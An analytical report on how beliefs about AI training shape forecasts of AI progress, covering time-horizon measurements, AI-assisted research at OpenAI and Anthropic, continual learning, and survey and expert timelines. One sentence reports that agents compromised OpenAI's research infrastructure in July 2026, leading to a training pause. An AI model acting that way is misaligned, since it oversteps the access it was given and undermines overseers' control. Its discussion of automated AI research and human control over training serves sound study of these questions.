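Average scores across many tests are steadier than scores on single tests, but their trends also depend on what developers do. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The faster rate came from a new training method, so nobody could have derived it from the loss curve.

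The people with the most information also misjudge when advances will come, sometimes by being too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI forecast that AI would make small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Six months later, its own model disproved Erdős's conjecture, which seems more significant than the discoveries it had forecast for 2026.

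### How far practice on one task carries over

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence". The phrase suggests that intelligence is a single quantity and that models improve at everything at once. But the strengths he described were in programming, presentations, spreadsheets and browser use, which are specific skills that developers build training tasks for.

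Training works best where a grader can reliably tell a better answer from a worse one. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and a judge picks correctly with probability q. The judgement then provides

information = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A software test that is right 99% of the time provides 0.92 bits. An expert who can pick the better of two research plans only 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits, so it takes about 32 expert judgements to match one software test. The judgements are also slower and more expensive. A test suite may finish in minutes, while it may take months to find out whether a research plan was any good.

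Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks is useful elsewhere. R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps and try another approach, which helps with legal questions as well as mathematical ones. But these skills don't supply missing facts about the law or a sense of which argument will persuade a judge. InstructGPT, an early example of transfer, followed instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its post-training data.

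The history of coding and mathematics suggests that broad gains have also required broad data. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* notes that GitHub, where programmers share code, has 28 million public repositories and 500 million merged changes a year. Mathematics had no comparable record, so developers assembled one. Alibaba's Qwen team gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it synthetic, for a single family of models. If training on code had improved models' mathematics equally, the team would have had little reason to do this. The essay acknowledges that larger models explain part of the improvement.

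*Forecasting Downstream Performance* mentions that a handful of underlying skills explain benchmark scores well, which seems to support broad transfer. But developers train on many subjects at once, so scores in law and mathematics could rise together because a company paid for data in both, even if training on one didn't help with the other.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents succeeded at jobs its researchers gave them. The estimate was 79% for jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for jobs that involved writing the code that runs models for users. How easily the work can be checked can't alone explain this gap, since engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. The jobs may also differ in difficulty, in how much of the company's own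 software an agent must understand, or in how clearly researchers describe them.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers a reason why gains in subjects with checkable answers might spread. For early reasoning models such as o1 and R1, longer reasoning probably stopped helping once it reached the length of their longest training attempts. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, so a model trained on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens might still benefit from using a million. Tillman expects this to work best in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can assess whether it is getting closer to a solution. Tillman thinks the same approach is likely to extend to other subjects as models get better at detecting small differences in quality.

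### What AI does in the making of AI

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by stating that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". People usually call the end point recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI and the improved version does so again. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, said of OpenAI's use of the term, "I think it's their new AGI", referring to the company's older goal of artificial general intelligence.

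Talk of self-improvement runs together activities that differ a great deal:

| What the AI does | How the weights change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes research code, and runs and watches experiments | In a training run that people decide to start | Routine at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Writes or grades training data | In a training run that people decide to start | Routine across the industry |
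| Learns lasting lessons while in use | Continuously, in the deployed model | Not how ordinary chatbots work |

Reinforcement learning resembles self-improvement because the weights change in response to the model's own attempts. But people choose or approve the tasks and graders, and decide when training stops.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* is more dramatic than its article, which says that agents still needed frequent human input on difficult tasks. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that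 would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

The September figures also included 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. This figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding an improvement. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) corrects the easy misreading that research had become about three times faster.

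A second report followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". It measures success at tasks that researchers handed to agents:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period. A team that gave agents only model-serving code would record a 25% success rate. If 39 of every 100 jobs were later monitoring jobs, the same agents would record 46%. OpenAI's mix surely didn't change that much, and its agents did improve, but better models can't explain all of the doubling. The success rate also excludes every task that researchers chose to keep for themselves.

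Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

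Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, so the estimate isn't fully independent of Claude.

### Faster code and faster research

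Even a very large speedup in one part of research can have a modest effect on the whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old speed,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Kwa, of METR, argues in a post on LessWrong that more code does not mean equally faster research, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If AI makes half of the research work ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the overall speed would only double. This calculation is too pessimistic if researchers can switch to projects that need more code and less human thought. It also leaves out the chips needed to run experiments, which limit the speedup however quickly an agent writes the code.

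The best outside evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is close to METR's estimate but omits that the estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most easily. METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

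### Why models don't yet keep learning

A model that truly trained itself would need continual learning, which means updating its weights repeatedly from new experience without losing what it knew before. Many people believe that chatbots already do this with their conversations. The main technical obstacle is forgetting, which a model with a single weight, w, can illustrate. Suppose its loss is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w + 1)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Further training on the new task alone moves w to −1, which raises the loss on the old task from 0 to 4.

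A large model has billions of weights, and training can often find settings that suit both an old task and a new one, but only if it still penalizes losing the old skill. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT by mixing pretraining text into the later training. This works for a planned training run, but it is harder for a model that must learn from each day's work, because someone has to decide which old skills to rehearse and check that none has been lost.

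A deployed model would also need a way to select which experiences to learn from, because users make mistakes and some would try to teach it bad behaviour. Every update produces a slightly different model, so safety tests on last week's weights may not apply to this week's. Companies avoid much of this by keeping the weights fixed and saving notes outside the model, but notes don't give it a skill the way training does.

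Frequent retraining could have much the same effect for users as learning during conversations. If agents could prepare the data, start the training job and test the result, a company could release new weights every few days. That would be self-improvement for most practical purposes.

### The case that these beliefs are early

The belief that models improve themselves without people was false in late 2026, but development was clearly moving in that direction. Models' unaided success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from about one in eight to one in three in seven months. Agents went from carrying out people's ideas for GPT-6 Astra to contributing some of the ideas for its successor. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

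Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the stronger conclusion that full RSI could arrive within a year if recent trends continue. He relies on METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. METR writes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

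Optimists about scaling have a similar defence. When GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps, and the company's pretraining loss then fell faster than ever. The promise was well founded, but not on scaling laws alone. The Decoder guessed that OpenAI meant to build better reasoning models on the new base model, as it had built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. People with inside knowledge of a project can make confident forecasts that outsiders can't make from the public curve alone.

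Even fully automated research would leave open who decides to train the next model. OpenAI says people judge which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used most of those chips for work on other models, so total computing for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

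## How beliefs about training affect forecasts of AI progress

A belief about training doesn't come with a date. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to decide what drives improvement, how fast that driver will grow, and how much ability would be enough to matter. A common threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who repeat the common beliefs seldom spell out these steps. Taken literally, the beliefs imply roughly this:

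| Belief | Capability over time | Arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models can only imitate people | Rises, then levels off near the ability of the people who wrote the text | Not with language models, unless human-level ability is enough |
| Human text is running out | Rises until some year between 2026 and 2032, then stays flat | Either before the text runs out or after someone finds a method that needs less of it |
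| AI-written text ruins models | Peaks, then falls as AI output fills the web | Further away each year |
| Scaling has ended | Nearly flat since 2024, apart from refinements | Decades away, or dependent on an unknown breakthrough |
| Progress is automatic | Continues at the recent rate or faster | Wherever the extended line crosses the threshold, often 2027 to 2030 |

The belief that models cannot surpass the people they learn from is weaker support for a late arrival of transformative AI than it seems. Even if models level off at the ability of a competent professional, a company could run a million copies around the clock, which might transform the economy. Running out of training data would also matter less if models were already very capable by then.

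*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post written after GPT-4.5 disappointed people, argues that anyone who expected AGI (artificial general intelligence) soon because pretraining kept working should expect it later if pretraining has stopped working, and that most such people had barely changed their minds. The post treats the update from success and the update from failure as equal in size. Probability theory instead requires that a person's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the present one. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and is 80% sure that pretraining will keep working. If success would raise the 30% to 35%, failure has to lower it to 10%, because 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. The more confident people were in scaling, the more a real failure should have changed their forecasts.

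One commenter replied to the post that pretraining doesn't need to scale forever, only until it produces base models good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into automated AI researchers. Another thought GPT-4.5 was too small an increase in scale to judge pretraining by. This commenter estimated that it used perhaps three times the compute of the models it compared poorly with, whereas the compute of the largest training systems would grow by a factor of 1,700 to 3,500 between 2022 and the end of the decade. OpenAI's loss figures later showed a pause in pretraining followed by a steep improvement, so people who had moved their forecasts much later would have had to move them earlier again.

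### What a time horizon of 27 hours means

Many forecasts now start from a measure called the time horizon. METR introduced it in 2025 because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the figure would be

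27 hours × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks. If progress had stopped, it would still be 27 hours.

The hours are those a person would need, not the time the AI spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the standard procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits a curve that can be written as

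chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points give a slope b of about 0.8, which means GPT-5 had about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The same curve puts its 99% horizon at only half a minute, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model's 80% horizon would be only about five hours.

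The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee much less time. Long tasks must also be coherent, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

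The projected 270 hours depends on the doubling time, which has changed repeatedly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Starting from 27 hours, the different rates lead to very different results a year later:

| Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run rate) | 90 hours |
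| 135 days (2025) | 176 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 272 hours |

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. How much harder a 270-hour task is than a 27-hour one is unknown, since the earlier task set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem. Without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, "exponential" and "hitting the wall" describe only the measure, not ability.

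The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would put the true horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

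The software tasks used to measure progress also come from the area where training works best. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In METR's tests of judgement, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks, but a line fitted to software tasks doesn't show how fast.

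The flat projection is harder to defend. The horizon would stay at 27 hours until November 2027 only if the models that laboratories have trained but not released were no better at these tasks than the public ones, and another year of reinforcement learning added nothing. OpenAI's best unreleased model already predicts text better than its best public one. A slower rise would be unsurprising, but no measurement so far suggests a complete stop.

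### Forecasts that were too slow

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted several forecasts based on clear views of how training works. Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, treated pretraining as the source of broad ability and post-training as a way to tune existing abilities. He wrote that if the sceptics he interviewed were right, AI tools would make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. Programming and academia would change dramatically, but the job market might not. In a radio interview broadcast by NSPR (2025), he said more bluntly that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board".

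Newport's account of pretraining fits OpenAI's loss figures for that period quite well, but his account of post-training fits less well with what followed. The best time horizon rose from a little over 2 hours to 27 hours in 15 months, and although the tasks changed in between, that increase is hard to call gradual. Newport also thought the new gains felt narrow, more like a software update than the broad improvement of earlier models, and METR's judgement tests give that view some support. His prediction about jobs covers "the next few years", so it is too early to judge.

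Newport's essay also includes a numerical forecast. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, called generative AI "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market", and the psychologist Gary Marcus agreed but allowed that it might reach a hundred billion. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Within 15 months of the essay, one company's annual rate had therefore exceeded Zitron's figure for the whole market. Marcus's upper figure was closer, though the market also includes other companies' sales.

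AI researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews surveys of people who publish at AI conferences. The 2022 respondents thought models would learn to write simple Python programs in about 2027. A year later the forecast was 2025, though models could arguably do it already. The respondents knew how pretraining worked, so ignorance of the basics can't explain the error.

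One noisy estimate can greatly change a well-informed forecaster's view. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be at most about 40. She had extended METR's trend and added a little for signs of acceleration. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this forecast much too conservative, because METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but it used harder tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

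### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. No existing test settles such a claim, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a relevant trial from about a year after Musk's deadline. Six models were given real work from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Dario Amodei's prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 still has a year left.

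Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. In the scenario they described, developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning, and models would reach eight-hour time horizons by about August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been about 50% faster than its historical rate, which was slower than the arguments had allowed for. The mechanism was sound, but models didn't pass eight hours until about six months later, if the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly right.

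The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario predicted that the best model would solve 85% of problems on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach an annual rate of $18 billion, slightly below the actual rate of about $20 billion.

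Outsiders noticed part of this early. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter on tdo's post noted that *AI 2027*'s graph showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, and correctly doubted that any model would get there by then from GPT-5's 25 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since explained that the graph contained an error and that progress almost exactly matched the central path of the model behind it. Their explanation is fair, but it does little to help people who relied on the graph.

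An older forecast relied even more directly on extrapolating trends. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added up expected growth in computing power and improvements in training to argue that AGI was plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard named after his essay, graded eight of his main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, had clearly failed.

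Forecasts of a slowdown have also been wrong so far. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, though the forecast has another year to come true.

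### What surveys expect

Surveys of expected dates have produced answers decades apart:

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Volunteers in a forecasting survey | 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Experts on a forecasting panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050 |
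| Superforecasters on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The first survey had 2,778 respondents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Their date for human-level intelligence was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. However, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the same researchers asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys and adds that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI.

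The 2030 figure comes from a different kind of sample, made up of volunteers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. The volunteers' short-term forecasts were good. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. That gives their 2030 date some credibility, but predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is much easier than predicting that date.

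The panel in the last two rows is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from April and May 2026 for AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the dates in the table assume that this happens. The experts' median date is 2050, but they put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier.

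Questions about what other panelists will think can confuse people. The Forecasting Research Institute made an error in presenting an earlier question of this kind and corrected it after readers complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The three groups differed more on a nearer milestone. Asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks that take a person 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that most respondents expected by the end of the year had therefore already happened.

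LEAP also asked respondents to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Experts thought a "technology of the century" such as electricity was the most likely comparison, but gave a 35% chance that AI would reach one of the two higher levels, which come closest to transformative AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average on the ten-point scale rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

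Experts themselves disagree widely about AI progress. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

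### Whether the mistakes cause the misjudgements

None of the surveys described here shows whether people who think a chatbot looks up its answers also expect slower AI progress. Many Americans hold that belief, and LEAP's public respondents put the eight-hour milestone seven years later than its experts did. But these results come from different people answering different questions, so they don't establish that the public expects slower progress because it misunderstands training.

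Even if people who misunderstand training forecast AI progress differently, the misunderstanding might not be the cause. People who follow AI closely probably know more about training, but they have probably also seen more of what recent models can do, and that exposure could explain the difference. To separate the two, researchers could teach a random half of a sample how reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works, without mentioning any results, and then compare both halves' forecasts. They would also need questions that resolve within a year or two to check whether the forecasts became more accurate, since a change in someone's AGI date is not necessarily an improvement.

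Evidence on forecast accuracy gives little reason to expect beliefs about training to have a large effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast long-term risks, including risks from AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Only some of the questions concerned AI, so this isn't a clean test, but AI researchers also badly underestimated how soon models would write code. Individual arguments such as Newport's clearly link a view of training to an expected pace of progress, though these surveys don't show whether such arguments change the public's expectations.

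### Long timelines without the errors

Someone can understand every stage of training and still expect transformative AI to take decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this forecast in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, which is slower, and from adopting them, which is much slower. Factories gained little from electricity for decades because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reason to adopt AI cautiously because their mistakes can do serious harm. On this view, the economy might still change at an ordinary pace even if METR reported a time horizon of 270 hours in 2027.

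The usual reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, because they can use their own tools as soon as those tools work, and AI research is mostly done on computers. If AI automated that research, much stronger systems could arrive before most businesses had adapted to the old ones, and businesses might not have to change as much to use some of the new systems. This answers the argument about how fast capability grows, but it is a weaker answer about the economy, because a superhuman researcher would still depend on other people to approve a drug or build a power station.

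Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host, bases his doubts about rapid AI progress on how models learn. In a 2025 essay, he compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student better written instructions. Employees become valuable by picking up preferences and small lessons over months, which a model with fixed weights can't do. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, a fairly short timeline by most standards but longer than many in the industry had. People who expect faster progress reply that frequent retraining may be good enough, and that AI can help with research on continual learning.

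A third argument is about compute. The compute used for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the total compute budget for long, and, as Ord argued, a model learns less from it per unit of compute as tasks get longer. *METR Time Horizons* accepts this argument and still gives a median of about three years to AGI, so the argument is a stronger reason to expect slower growth than to expect that AGI is far off.

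Performance on benchmarks also differs from performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the best models in September, he estimates an 80% success horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real research tasks and 9 minutes on Google's. The benchmark estimate is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

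Part of this gap comes from the estimate, not the benchmark. METR directly measured a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, so its 80% horizon must be well below 26.7 hours. But a large difference remains. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam himself lists the main objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible. Hong's results at Epoch AI are consistent with Naam's, because the two models that lead Epoch's index also fell short of its employee standard.

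### The case for 2027

The group behind *AI 2027* moved to later dates and then returned to early ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of human work rather than three. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that change alone brings the date forward by nearly six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what horizon is enough, or whether any finite horizon is, and began to rely more on how much AI speeds up engineers.

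Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply in November 2026 because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from the report that AI progress at the company was 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several simple extrapolations support the date for the superhuman researcher, with results between July 2027 and mid-2028.

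These extrapolations are less independent than they look, since most of them extend recent trends in the same industry and some use the companies' own reports. The 1.7 figure also has the same weaknesses as METR's estimate. Besides the redactions, METR says that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a forecaster's model, either the model or the observation may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly attributed the mismatch to the model.

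Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. A twofold speedup rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back progress. But a shortage could still slow progress later, when AI researchers can think of far more experiments than the company can run. Some training methods may also work only at a scale that needs more chips, however clever the researchers are.

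The 2027 forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows frontier development. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, but they want companies to pause or slow down. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay twenty days after they published.
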